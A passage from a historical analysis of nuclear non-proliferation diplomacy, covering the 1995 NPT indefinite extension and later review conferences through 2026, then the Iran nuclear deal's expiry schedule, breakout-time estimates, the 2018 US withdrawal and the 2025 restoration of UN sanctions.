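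American pressure was sometimes blunter. Venezuela's delegate, Adolfo Taylhardat, had proposed a 25-year extension, and Mexico's, Miguel Marín Bosch, was a well-known advocate of disarmament. According to the summary of the discussions in Onderco and Nuti, the White House contacted the leaders of both countries and asked Mexico to silence Marín Bosch and Venezuela to remove Taylhardat. Taylhardat left the conference, and colleagues noticed that Marín Bosch was unusually quiet.

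Dhanapala had personally preferred extending the treaty for rolling periods. Graham told him that the United States would never vote for anything but indefinite extension and would be happy to win by one vote. Dhanapala thought that a divided vote would damage confidence in the treaty, so he looked for terms on which the minority would accept indefinite extension. In the second week he began private consultations with about 25 delegations. He reasoned that a tougher review process might give the non-nuclear states back some of the leverage over disarmament that they feared losing.

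The package that came out of these talks put two other decisions beside the extension. One strengthened the review process. Preparatory meetings, normally of ten days, would take place in each of the three years before a review conference and would deal with substance as well as procedure. The other, called Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament, set out the goals against which the reviews would measure progress. On disarmament there were three:

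- a treaty banning nuclear tests, no later than 1996;
- the immediate start and early conclusion of talks on a treaty to stop the production of fissile material for weapons;
- "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals.

Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, pressed for cross-references between the decisions, so that nobody could later read the extension on its own. But only the extension was legally binding. Dhanapala described the other two decisions as "politically binding", and no text set out what would happen to the treaty if the nuclear powers broke their promises. The nuclear powers could accept the Principles and Objectives because they set no timetable for disarmament. They also took care to avoid anything that looked like a condition, and the drafters even moved the three decisions onto separate lines to prevent that impression. Iran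 nevertheless called the result a "conditional" indefinite extension. It had a political case, but in law the non-nuclear states had given their whole side of the bargain on 11 May and had to trust the nuclear powers to keep theirs.

Egypt bargained separately and gained more than its position seemed to allow. On 9 May fourteen Arab states introduced a resolution that expressed concern about Israel's uninspected nuclear facilities and called on Israel to join the treaty. The United States refused to single out Israel. Egypt's diplomats knew they could not stop the extension, but they could force the vote that Dhanapala was trying to avoid. They insisted that the conference either vote on both the extension and the resolution or adopt both without a vote. The compromise resolution did not name Israel. It called on every state in the region to join the treaty and endorsed a Middle East zone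 free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The Arab states refused to sponsor the weaker text, so the United States, Britain and Russia did.

### The promises since 1995

Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, within the deadline, although France and China had carried out nuclear tests after the 1995 conference. Thirty years later it is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States now accuses China of a prohibited test in 2020. The United States also tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the 2026 conference's draft document, but most other states resisted.

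The test ban was the only one of the three disarmament goals with a deadline. That deadline applied only to writing the test-ban treaty, and governments had no deadline for ratifying it.

There is no treaty on fissile material. In 2026 negotiators removed or weakened even the draft's reference to voluntary moratoriums on producing it. American and Russian arsenals shrank a good deal after 1995, mostly under bilateral treaties. The last of these treaties had expired by the time the parties met in 2026, and China was building up its forces.

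The Middle East zone has not been created either, and Israel remains outside the treaty. The 1995 resolution has become a regular cause of deadlock. It contributed to the collapse of the 1998 preparatory meeting, where the United States and Egypt disagreed about the resolution's status. In 2015 the United States blocked the review conference's final document over a proposal for a conference on the zone.

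The stronger review process has had a mixed record. By 2000 the Acronym Institute thought that the nuclear powers "seemed to regret having agreed to so much in 1995" and were resisting any mechanism that others could use to put pressure on them. The process did produce two substantial documents, and Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, note that the 2000 conference agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament and the 2010 conference on 22 actions. The conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 produced no agreed outcome. The 1995 conference itself failed to agree on a final declaration because its disarmament committee was deadlocked. Measured by agreed documents, the "strengthened" process has done worse than the old one, with two from five conferences since the extension compared with two from four before it.

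### The 2026 Review Conference

The most recent review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, again without an agreed outcome. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, produced several drafts, each shorter or weaker than the one before, but did not put the final one forward for adoption. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three review conferences in a row had never failed before.

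The immediate cause of the deadlock at the 11th Review Conference was a paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern of conferences deadlocking over a single regional issue. In 2015 it was a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman concludes that the conferences cannot ignore regional issues but should not focus on them.

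But the failure was less accidental than that reading suggests. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) acknowledges that something else might have made the conference fail if Iran had not. The five nuclear powers disagreed about almost everything else, but Flatoff and Kimball describe them working together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. By the last day, in Elbahtimy's account, the draft was so weak that many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether it passed.

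Two of the deletions directly concern the 1995 bargain. Early drafts would have had the nuclear powers report on their disarmament record, and discuss the reports with the other parties, in every review cycle. The last draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary". According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the other deletion was the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. In 1995 Algeria had welcomed solemn assurances from the main nuclear powers on this point, and China had affirmed it in its own speech.

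On the last day of the conference, the United States tried to salvage the section on the review process by proposing it as a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it. Arms Control Today's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* notes that the failed document would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010, so the parties did not even restate their old promises. The American delegate asked whether the review conferences were still relevant. The next one is due in 2031.

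None of this affects the treaty's legal force. If the parties had chosen a single 25-year extension in 1995, they would have had to replace the treaty by 2020, between two review conferences that failed to agree on a final document. This is the best argument for permanence, though supporters of permanence could not have known in 1995 how strong it would become.

### A reason to hedge, or a lever

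The supporters' own argument was that permanence built confidence. France, speaking for the European Union, said that it had strengthened the norm against proliferation and increased the trust between states that nuclear trade and disarmament depended on. Algeria welcomed the "legal permanence and stability". Governments that expect their neighbours to stay bound by the treaty have less reason to prepare for a time when they aren't.

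Events since 1995 are consistent with this. The treaty now has 191 parties, up from 178. The newcomers include Brazil, which thought in 1968 that 25 years was too long but later joined when the treaty had no end date. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But no member is known to have prepared for the treaty's possible end in 1995, so it is hard to show that permanence stopped any actual hedging. The preparations on Rosecrance's list also remained legal after the treaty became permanent.

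France had expected permanence to help disarmament, but Malaysia and Nigeria disagreed. Malaysia's delegate, Agam, called indefinite extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear powers, and Nigeria's delegate, Gambari, said that it removed the urge to negotiate quickly on disarmament. The nuclear powers' record on their promises supports Malaysia and Nigeria's view more than France's. Graham took a middle position after the conference, warning that the treaty's permanence would itself be in danger if the nuclear powers failed to meet the Principles and Objectives, above all on reductions. The nuclear powers have met few of these commitments, but the treaty has survived so far.

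The opponents of permanent extension may have overrated the leverage they lost. A threat to end the treaty works only if members are prepared to carry it out, and the treaty protected its weaker members from one another. Under Indonesia's plan, a majority would have had to end it in 2020. The weaker parties had more modest leverage in 1995, which Egypt understood best. The nuclear powers wanted a large majority and, if possible, no vote, and they would make some concessions to get both.

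The Rotterdam discussions suggest that each side believed its own argument at the time. Participants recalled that the main American motive was fear of proliferation in unfriendly countries such as Iraq and Iran, together with worry about what would happen when a fixed extension expired. Leading non-aligned states, disappointed by 25 years of slow disarmament, were asking how to use the extension to get more concessions, so they did think they had leverage. Many smaller delegations cared more about the environmental effects of uranium mining than about disarmament.

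This evidence is limited because the veterans were speaking 23 years later and most came from states that had campaigned for permanence. None came from Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico or Nigeria, so the speeches of May 1995 are a better guide to what the opponents thought.

According to veterans of the negotiations, the American government had concluded by November 1994 that it would have to concede something, though Western delegations arrived in New York without having worked out a package. The five nuclear powers regarded the two extra decisions as an acceptable concession. The United States was also ready to consider a legally binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, which Nigeria had asked for in 1988. China would not change its position on such promises, and Washington never had to make the offer. The non-nuclear states were still asking for that promise in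 2026, when negotiators removed or weakened the first draft's stronger wording on it.

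## The Iran nuclear deal's schedule of expiry dates and the dispute over it

Iran belongs to the NPT as a non-nuclear state, so it had already accepted a permanent ban on nuclear weapons when it negotiated the nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). It concluded the deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. In return for the lifting of economic sanctions, Iran accepted limits on civil nuclear work that went far beyond what the treaty requires. In 1967 Robert Kranich had told the Italians that a ban on preparing to make nuclear weapons was "non-negotiable". The six powers negotiated something close to such a ban with Iran, but most of its limits had end dates between 2020 and 2041.

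### Enrichment and breakout time

In natural uranium, about seven atoms in every 1,000 (0.7 percent) are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, which separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Removing 800 uranium-238 atoms from 1,000 atoms of natural uranium leaves a mixture that is 3.5 percent uranium-235, and removing another 192 raises that to nearly 90 percent. A country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has therefore already done most of the work of enriching it to bomb grade.

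Breakout time is the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on the number and quality of Iran's centrifuges and on the size and enrichment level of its uranium stockpile. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). Iran's oldest centrifuge, the IR-1, does about one SWU a year, according to Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, and the usual benchmark for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. By the standard formula, producing that much from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 SWU, so 5,000 IR-1s would need about a year.

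Before the deal, Iran had installed nearly 20,000 centrifuges, about half of which were running, and had stockpiled about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The Washington Institute calculated that 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about three months starting from natural uranium, but in only four to six weeks starting from uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. The American government estimated that the programme as it stood would need two to three months.

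These figures cover only the time needed to produce the uranium. Iran would still have to turn it into a working weapon, and a state with a single crude bomb invites attack and cannot deter it. Many estimates also assume the worst case, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* points out. But both supporters and opponents of the deal used breakout time in their arguments, and the measure does show how much warning other governments would get of a breakout at the declared plants.

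### The schedule

The deal's time limits ran from two dates. The United Nations measures ran from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015. Most of the nuclear limits ran from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps and the UN and the European Union lifted most of their sanctions. The table follows the text in The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015) and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), which endorsed the deal. The IR-2m, IR-4, IR-6 and IR-8 are centrifuges that are newer and faster than the IR-1.

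| Restriction | Length | End date | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN restrictions on arms sales to and from Iran | 5 years | October 2020 | No UN limit |
| UN restrictions on ballistic missiles and missile technology | 8 years | October 2023 | No UN limit |
| Resolution 2231 as a whole, including the power to restore UN sanctions | 10 years | October 2025 | The Security Council stops considering Iran's nuclear programme |
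| IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges made only for permitted research | 8 years | January 2024 | Up to 200 of each type a year without rotors, and with rotors after January 2026 |
| Uranium tests on only four advanced types, in small groups | 10 years, eased after 8½ | January 2026 (eased July 2024) | Larger tests under Iran's enrichment plan |
| No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 | Gradual growth under Iran's enrichment plan |
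| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 | No set level |
| Stockpile of no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | 15 years | January 2031 | No set amount |
| Enrichment only at Natanz, and none at the Fordow plant | 15 years | January 2031 | Iran's choice of site |
| No separation of plutonium from spent fuel | 15 years | January 2031 | A statement that Iran "does not intend" to do it |
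| Monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | January 2036 | Ordinary inspections |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 | Ordinary inspections |
| No work on designing a nuclear explosive device | No end date | None | Not applicable |

The permanent ban on weapon design went further than the NPT, which allows the implosion tests on Rosecrance's list. The JCPOA barred Iran from simulating nuclear explosions on computers. It also barred explosive systems suitable for a nuclear device, unless the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's parties, approved them for another purpose. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access than the basic NPT arrangements. But Iran promised only to "seek" ratification of the protocol by October 2023, and its parliament could refuse.

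The clauses on the transfer of missile technology were binding, but the clause on missile tests was not. Iran Watch's *What the Iran Deal Says (and Doesn't Say) about Iran's Ballistic Missiles* quotes the latter, which only "called upon" Iran not to carry out tests.

Unlike the NPT, the JCPOA required no conference or vote when a term ran out, and each limit lapsed automatically on its date. The parties' foreign ministers were to meet every two years and could adopt new decisions, but only by consensus, which gave Iran a veto over any extension. The timetable included only one test of Iran's conduct, which could bring dates forward but not postpone them. If the IAEA concluded early that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, the UN's arms and missile restrictions would also end early.

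The six powers would also lose snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, before some of the limits on Iran expired. Under snapback, a party that accused Iran of serious violations could notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore restore them with its veto. Snapback was to end in October 2025, three months before the cap on centrifuges and more than five years before the limits on enrichment level and stockpile. If Iran broke those limits after snapback ended, new UN sanctions would need the consent of Russia and China.

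Unlike the NPT, the deal also regulated how Iran could prepare for the restrictions to expire. For eight and a half years Iran could test IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges only in small groups, and after that in groups of up to 30. It could make centrifuges without rotors from January 2024, two years before it could make complete ones. For ten years, it needed the Joint Commission's approval to take new designs beyond computer modelling. These rules slowed Iran's preparations, but they also made clear which ones were permitted.

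### Breakout time after year ten

The deal's public text contained few details about enrichment after January 2026. Those were in a separate plan, which Iran submitted to the IAEA and which the six powers approved. The Associated Press obtained the plan in July 2016 and published the main figures in a story that CBS News also ran. Two weeks later the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, quoted the plan section by section in *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016).

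For the first ten years, 5,060 IR-1s would provide about 5,000 SWU a year. The American government estimated that breakout would take at least 12 months at that capacity, starting from only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. In years 11 to 13, Iran would replace the IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines, which would together provide about 12,500 SWU. It would also test one full-size group of 150 IR-6s, adding 975 SWU, and one of 84 IR-8s, adding 1,092. Total capacity at the end of year 13 would be 14,567 SWU, about three times the earlier level, so the Institute for Science and International Security divided 12 months by three and estimated a breakout time of four months.

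The plan called for roughly even growth over the three years. On the same simple scaling, breakout time would be about eight months at the end of year 11 and six at the end of year 12. This largely reconciles two statements that seemed to conflict in 2016. The Associated Press reported that breakout time would fall to six months or less. The State Department replied that it would come down gradually and would not be halved by year 11, because the cap on the stockpile lasted until year 15. Both could be right, since they were describing different years. (The Associated Press also dated the start of the expansion to January 2027, a year later than a count from Implementation Day gives.)

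After year 13 the plan set no limit on the number of IR-2m and IR-4 machines. According to the Institute, Iran intended to build up quickly to 100,000 SWU a year. That would cut breakout time to less than three weeks, and a larger stockpile after 2031 would cut it further. *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that opposed the deal, also put the eventual breakout time at a few weeks or less.

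These numbers are uncertain. Dividing by three may underestimate breakout time, as the Institute acknowledged. But the plan allowed 2,500 machines regardless of their output, so if Iran raised output to 6 SWU per machine, they would provide 15,000 SWU. Iran might also reinstall the IR-2ms it had in storage, which the Institute thought would reduce breakout time to seven months even in the first ten years. Brookings was less worried about stored machines, because Iran had never installed much more than 6,000 in a year and inspectors would be very unlikely to miss thousands of centrifuges being reinstalled.

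President Barack Obama described this decline himself in April 2015, after the parties had agreed an outline of the deal. He told National Public Radio that a "more relevant fear" than the uranium stockpile was that in years 13, 14 and 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges, and "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero" (Iran Watch, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, 2015). He argued that Iran was already only two to three months from having enough uranium for a bomb, and that the deal would keep it at least a year away for more than a decade. After that, he said, the United States would know much more about the programme, and a future president would have the same options as before.

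Republicans, including House Speaker John Boehner, seized on the remark. The State Department then said that Obama had been describing a future without a deal. The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment* (2015) described this explanation as hard to follow, because without a deal Iran's breakout time was already close to zero and would not take until year 13 to get there. Obama made the same concession in August. In remarks quoted in TheBlaze's *Obama* (2015), he asked what was wrong with a deal that lengthened breakout time for 15 years, even if it then returned to its 2015 level.

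### Why the limits had dates

Iran and the six powers agreed that the restrictions would be temporary before they negotiated how long each would last. Their interim agreement of November 2013, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*, provided for a final step lasting "for a period to be agreed upon", and for Iran to enjoy its full rights to nuclear energy under the NPT. The 2015 text promised that if Iran carried out the deal, its programme would be treated "in the same manner" as that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. Japan and several other members enrich uranium on that basis. Iran therefore accepted less favourable treatment than those members in exchange for a commitment that it would end.

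Steven Miller, an arms control scholar at Harvard quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025), observed that no other state had willingly accepted as many constraints or as much transparency as Iran did under the deal. Obama insisted that a deal should last at least ten years. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, later said that he had opposed the ten-year timeline and wanted a shorter one, but that the negotiators had ignored him. He may have been trying to avoid blame for an unpopular deal, but his account is consistent with what Iran sought elsewhere in the talks.

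The bargaining over length is clearest in the arms and missile restrictions. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, told Congress that Russia, China and Iran had wanted to lift them immediately, while the four Western governments had not. According to the Wisconsin Project's *What the Iran Deal Says (and Doesn't Say) about Iran's Ballistic Missiles*, the two sides settled on five years for arms and eight for missiles in the last days of the talks. The nuclear limits suggest a similar trade between length and severity, in which a longer cap would probably have had to be looser. The cap that most restricted Iran's industry lasted ten years. Monitoring lasted 20 years for centrifuge parts and 25 for uranium ore, and it reduced Iran's privacy somewhat but did not limit its production.

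The expiry dates helped make an unequal agreement acceptable to Iran, but so did the offer of economic relief. Obama said he assumed that Iran would not have entered any deal if its economy had not been under significant pressure. Because the negotiators offered relief from that pressure as well as eventual equality, there is no way to tell how long Iran would have agreed to wait for equality without the relief.

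The preface to the deal also described the limits as a way for the six powers to gradually gain confidence that Iran's programme was peaceful. This makes the term sound like a trial period, but the powers could not extend it if they gained less confidence than they had hoped. Much of the disagreement over the dates was about this.

### The case against the dates

Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, set out the main objection to the deal in a speech to the US Congress on 3 March 2015, four months before the deal was final (The Iran Primer, *Netanyahu Speech*, 2015). He warned that Iran might get a bomb by violating the deal, because "inspectors document violations; they don't stop them". But he saw an even greater danger that it would get one "by keeping the deal", since almost all the restrictions would expire in about a decade. He said Iran could then build an enormous enrichment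 programme with "full international legitimacy", and that Khamenei openly planned to have 190,000 centrifuges.

If each of those machines did one SWU a year, they could produce about three bombs' worth of uranium a month from natural uranium, and perhaps two or three times as much from a large stock of reactor-grade material. At that rate, anything but a small arsenal would take longer than the "matter of weeks" Netanyahu gave, but other governments would still have very little time to react. Netanyahu was less accurate about the timetable, because only the centrifuge limits in the final deal ended after ten years. The limits on stockpile and enrichment level lasted five years longer.

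The critics' strongest argument was that Iran could end up much closer to a bomb than in 2015 without breaking the deal. It could obey every rule, collect the benefits of lifted sanctions, use the permitted tests to find out which of its advanced centrifuges worked, and wait for the limits to lapse. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* traced this path through the deal's sections on enrichment capacity, centrifuge research, Iran's long-term enrichment plan and centrifuge manufacturing. Petrignani had called this situation "eight months pregnant" in 1967, but this time the agreement itself included a schedule for reaching it.

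Critics also worried about what Iran's rivals would do. Netanyahu predicted that Iran's neighbours would race to get nuclear weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security expected the growth in enrichment to increase the chance of war, possibly as early as year 9 and certainly by year 13. Iran's opponents might attack before the end date, because a government that expects only a few weeks' warning in 2031 has a reason to attack while it still has months.

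Netanyahu proposed keeping the restrictions until Iran stopped its aggression against its neighbours, stopped supporting terrorism and stopped threatening to destroy Israel, rather than letting them expire on fixed dates. Iran would then have had no reason to simply wait for them to end. But the conditions concerned Iran's foreign policy, not its nuclear programme, and Netanyahu did not say who would judge whether Iran had met them. If its adversaries were the judges, Iran would have seen little difference between this and a permanent limit. It might have accepted a narrower test, such as an IAEA finding, since the deal already allowed such a finding to bring some dates forward.

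### The case for accepting them

Supporters of the deal replied that the critics were comparing it with an agreement nobody had been offered. They argued that without a deal there would be no cap on centrifuges in 2016, let alone in 2026. Brookings compared a programme that had 20,000 centrifuges and more than 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium with one that had less than a third of the centrifuges and 3 percent of the uranium. Netanyahu answered that continued pressure would bring Iran back to accept better terms, because it needed a deal more than the United States did. Obama thought it was wrong to assume that more pressure would produce a better deal.

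If no better terms were available, Obama's position is hard to fault, because 12 months' warning for ten years and less afterwards is better than two or three months' warning throughout. But that comparison covers only warning time. By year 15, Iran would also have a richer economy and better centrifuges, and the UN sanctions that had pushed it to negotiate would have been gone for years. A future president would still have the military options that Obama had, against a programme that might be larger, but would need to rebuild the economic pressure.

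Another reply was that the important duties did not expire. The State Department said in 2016 that the ban on pursuing a weapon, and the ability to monitor Iran's programme, would continue indefinitely. This was true of the weapon ban and basic NPT inspections, but only partly true of the special inspections that made the deal unusual. Iran's duty to grant daily access to Natanz ended after 15 years, as did the procedure for settling disputes over access to suspect sites, which gave Iran at most 24 days to admit inspectors. After 2031, inspectors would have had a bigger programme to monitor with fewer powers. They would still have had a good chance of noticing a breakout at a declared plant, but with breakout time down to weeks, other governments would have had much less time to respond.

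Supporters also expected to negotiate further limits before the old ones ended. In April 2018 Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, called the deal a first step that was not sufficient by itself, according to The Iran Primer. Each expiry of the coffee agreements had led to a new bargain, but Iran, unlike a coffee exporter, gained from the lapse. If the talks failed, Iran would get the freedom to enrich that it had been waiting for, so the six powers would have to offer something new in return for an extension. They could have offered trade, investment or reactor fuel, and the United States could also have lifted sanctions unrelated to the nuclear programme. A follow-on deal was therefore possible, but it would have required large concessions.

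### What could be tested

While the deal was in force, the IAEA could verify whether Iran was keeping to the limits. It repeatedly reported that Iran was, most recently on 5 March 2018 according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2018). These reports were evidence against the prediction that Iran would cheat, but not against the claim that it would wait for the limits to expire. A government waiting until 2031 to pursue a bomb would comply just as carefully as one that had given up on it.

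The breakout forecasts were also testable, but only from 2026 onwards. Under the deal, inspectors would measure how much each type of centrifuge produced, and Iran would adjust the number of machines to match. These measurements would have shown whether breakout time was falling gradually, as the State Department said it would, or was on course to drop to a few weeks. They might also have shown that the advanced centrifuges didn't work well, since the IR-4 had already had problems and the IR-8 had not yet enriched any uranium.

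Iran's intentions would have been much harder to determine. The Institute for Science and International Security reported in 2016 that Iran seemed to be making, or trying to make, more centrifuge components than it needed to replace broken machines. Iran could have been preparing for the restrictions to expire, or just being cautious about spare parts. Deciding to buy enriched uranium abroad instead of expanding Natanz would have been better evidence of peaceful intentions, since the Institute thought Iran's own enrichment would almost certainly never make economic sense. But Iran did not have to make that decision before 2026.

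The claim that Iran would agree to further limits could have been tested at any time by making it an offer. But the only way to find out whether Iran, without a deal, would accept better terms under pressure or abandon all limits was to give up the deal.

### The attempt to extend the dates in 2018

President Donald Trump opposed the deal when he took office in 2017. On 12 January 2018 he gave Britain, France and Germany until 12 May to "fix the terrible flaws" in it, or he would stop waiving American sanctions. The United States wanted a supplemental agreement with the three European governments. The Taipei Times (2018) reported that Trump's team did not expect Iran, Russia or China to consider changes, but hoped those countries would accept them once the others had agreed.

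Brian Hook, the State Department's policy chief, led the American side. According to the Arms Control Association's *Europe Works to Save the JCPOA*, the negotiators made considerable progress on Iran's missiles and its role in the region, and the Europeans were open to the American demands on inspections. The two sides could not agree on the sunset clauses.

The Americans wanted sanctions to return automatically if Iran carried out advanced nuclear work that the deal would permit once its limits expired. The Europeans balked at this, as *Fate of Iran deal may rest on late European interventions* (Israel Hayom, April 2018) reported. Under the deal, the European Union had promised not to restore the sanctions it had lifted or impose new nuclear-related ones. Announcing penalties for permitted work without Iran's consent would have broken the agreement the Europeans were trying to save. It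 might also have given Iran grounds for leaving, since Iran had stated in the text that it would treat new nuclear sanctions as a reason to stop complying.

The Europeans had less trouble with missiles and regional policy because the JCPOA contained no limits on them, so a new agreement could add some without contradicting it. The sunset clauses were harder to change because each was part of what Iran had received in exchange for its concessions. The negotiators also offered Iran nothing for longer restrictions beyond the sanctions relief it had already been promised, so the talks provide very little evidence about whether Iran would have agreed to an extension in return for something more.

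France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and then Merkel went to Washington in the last week of April to make a final appeal. Mike Pompeo, the new secretary of state, told the European foreign ministers that he had shown Trump the draft but that it had not changed the president's mind. A senior American official explained to Axios that the Europeans "could not agree to end the sunset clauses" (*Pompeo signaled Iran deal withdrawal to European colleagues*, 2018). Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, more than two years before its first restriction was due to expire.

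## What happened to the Iran deal's dates, 2018 to 2026

The nuclear deal survived the American withdrawal of May 2018. The other parties stayed in, and Iran kept to its limits for about another year but lost most of the economic benefit. The United States ended its sanctions relief on 4 November 2018 and again threatened to penalize foreign companies that traded with Iran. The European Union and Britain left their own sanctions suspended. According to the law firm Debevoise's briefing *United Nations, European Union and United Kingdom Reimposed Sanctions on Iran* (2025), the American threat deterred most businesses from taking advantage of the suspension.

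From July 2019 Iran abandoned the main limits one at a time.

| Limit | Scheduled end | When Iran abandoned it |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | January 2031 | July 2019 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | January 2031 | July 2019 |
| Only small-scale tests of advanced centrifuges | January 2026 | September 2019 |
| No enrichment at Fordow | January 2031 | November 2019 |
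| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | January 2026 | January 2020 |

Each of these limits still had at least six years to run. Iran described the steps as a response to the American withdrawal and offered to reverse them if the economic benefits returned. In 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent. Of the 1,000 atoms of natural uranium in the earlier example, about 12 remain after enrichment to 60 percent, and removing four more gives bomb-grade material.

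Britain, France and Germany (the E3) started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 and then suspended it. Under President Joe Biden, the United States held indirect talks with Iran on restoring the deal, but these collapsed in 2022.

### Two end dates that arrived on time

The first end date in the timetable was 18 October 2020, for the UN restrictions on arms sales. The United States tried twice to stop them from lapsing. In August 2020 it asked the Security Council to prolong them, and only one other member voted in favour. It then tried to use snapback. Only a participant in the deal could do that, and Resolution 2231 named the United States as one. But *Iran* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council, recounts that most other members dismissed the attempt because the United States had left the deal. The arms restrictions lapsed on schedule,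 nine months after Iran had abandoned the last of the limits in the table.

The UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme ended in the same way on 18 October 2023, which the deal called Transition Day. The European Union and Britain were due to lift more of their own sanctions that day but kept them because Iran was breaking the deal. They could do this because their sanctions, unlike the UN restrictions, did not lapse automatically.

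Iran was in open breach on both dates, and the timetable had no provision for that. The other parties could either use snapback, which would restore all the UN sanctions at once, or let the date pass. They could not postpone a single date by a year or two in response to a violation.

### How snapback worked

The text of Resolution 2231, in United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), and the summary by Security Council Report give the following steps:

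1. A party took its complaint to the Joint Commission, which had up to 35 days to settle it. Foreign ministers and an advisory board could then consider it.
2. If that failed, the party notified the Security Council that it believed another party was guilty of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
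4. If no such resolution passed, six sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Normally a country that wants UN sanctions has to win nine votes and avoid a veto. Under snapback, a country that wanted to prevent sanctions had to win the nine votes and avoid a veto. The sanctions would return even if the Council held no vote. The complaining party could stop the process only by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem was resolved.

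Under its paragraph 8, Resolution 2231 was due to expire in October 2025, but if a party completed snapback before then, that paragraph lost its force and the old resolutions returned with no end date. The old resolutions were also stricter, since they required Iran to suspend enrichment completely, while the 2015 deal allowed it up to 3.67 percent. But using snapback risked reducing Iran's compliance in practice, because Iran had formally stated that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds for abandoning its commitments.

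### Why the Europeans acted in August 2025

The power to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. The E3 had had grounds to use it since 2019, but until it expired they could hold it back as a threat.

In June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations under the NPT. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. By August the E3 put Iran's enriched uranium at more than 8,400 kilograms, over 40 times the agreed limit of about 203 kilograms (the amount of uranium in 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas). Several hundred kilograms were enriched to up to 60 percent, and nobody outside Iran could confirm where they were. The E3 ministers described this highly enriched material as over nine "significant quantities", the IAEA's unit for roughly enough to make one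 bomb.

The procedure took 30 days, so the E3 had to notify the Council by about 17 September to finish before the power expired. In practice they had less time, because Russia would preside over the Council in October. Russia could not have vetoed the return of sanctions, but it could have made the procedure much more contentious. To finish in September, the E3 had to start by the end of August, about seven weeks before the official end date.

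In July the E3 had offered to extend snapback temporarily if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not take up the offer, and the E3 notified the Council on 28 August. Russia and China also proposed a six-month extension, to 18 April 2026. Their first draft would have stopped the Council from considering the deal's implementation during that time, and several members objected that this would prevent the E3 from using snapback. The revised draft dropped the clause but still required nothing of Iran, and the Council did not adopt it.

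On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine of the 15 members voted against, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, 20 days before the power to restore them would have expired.

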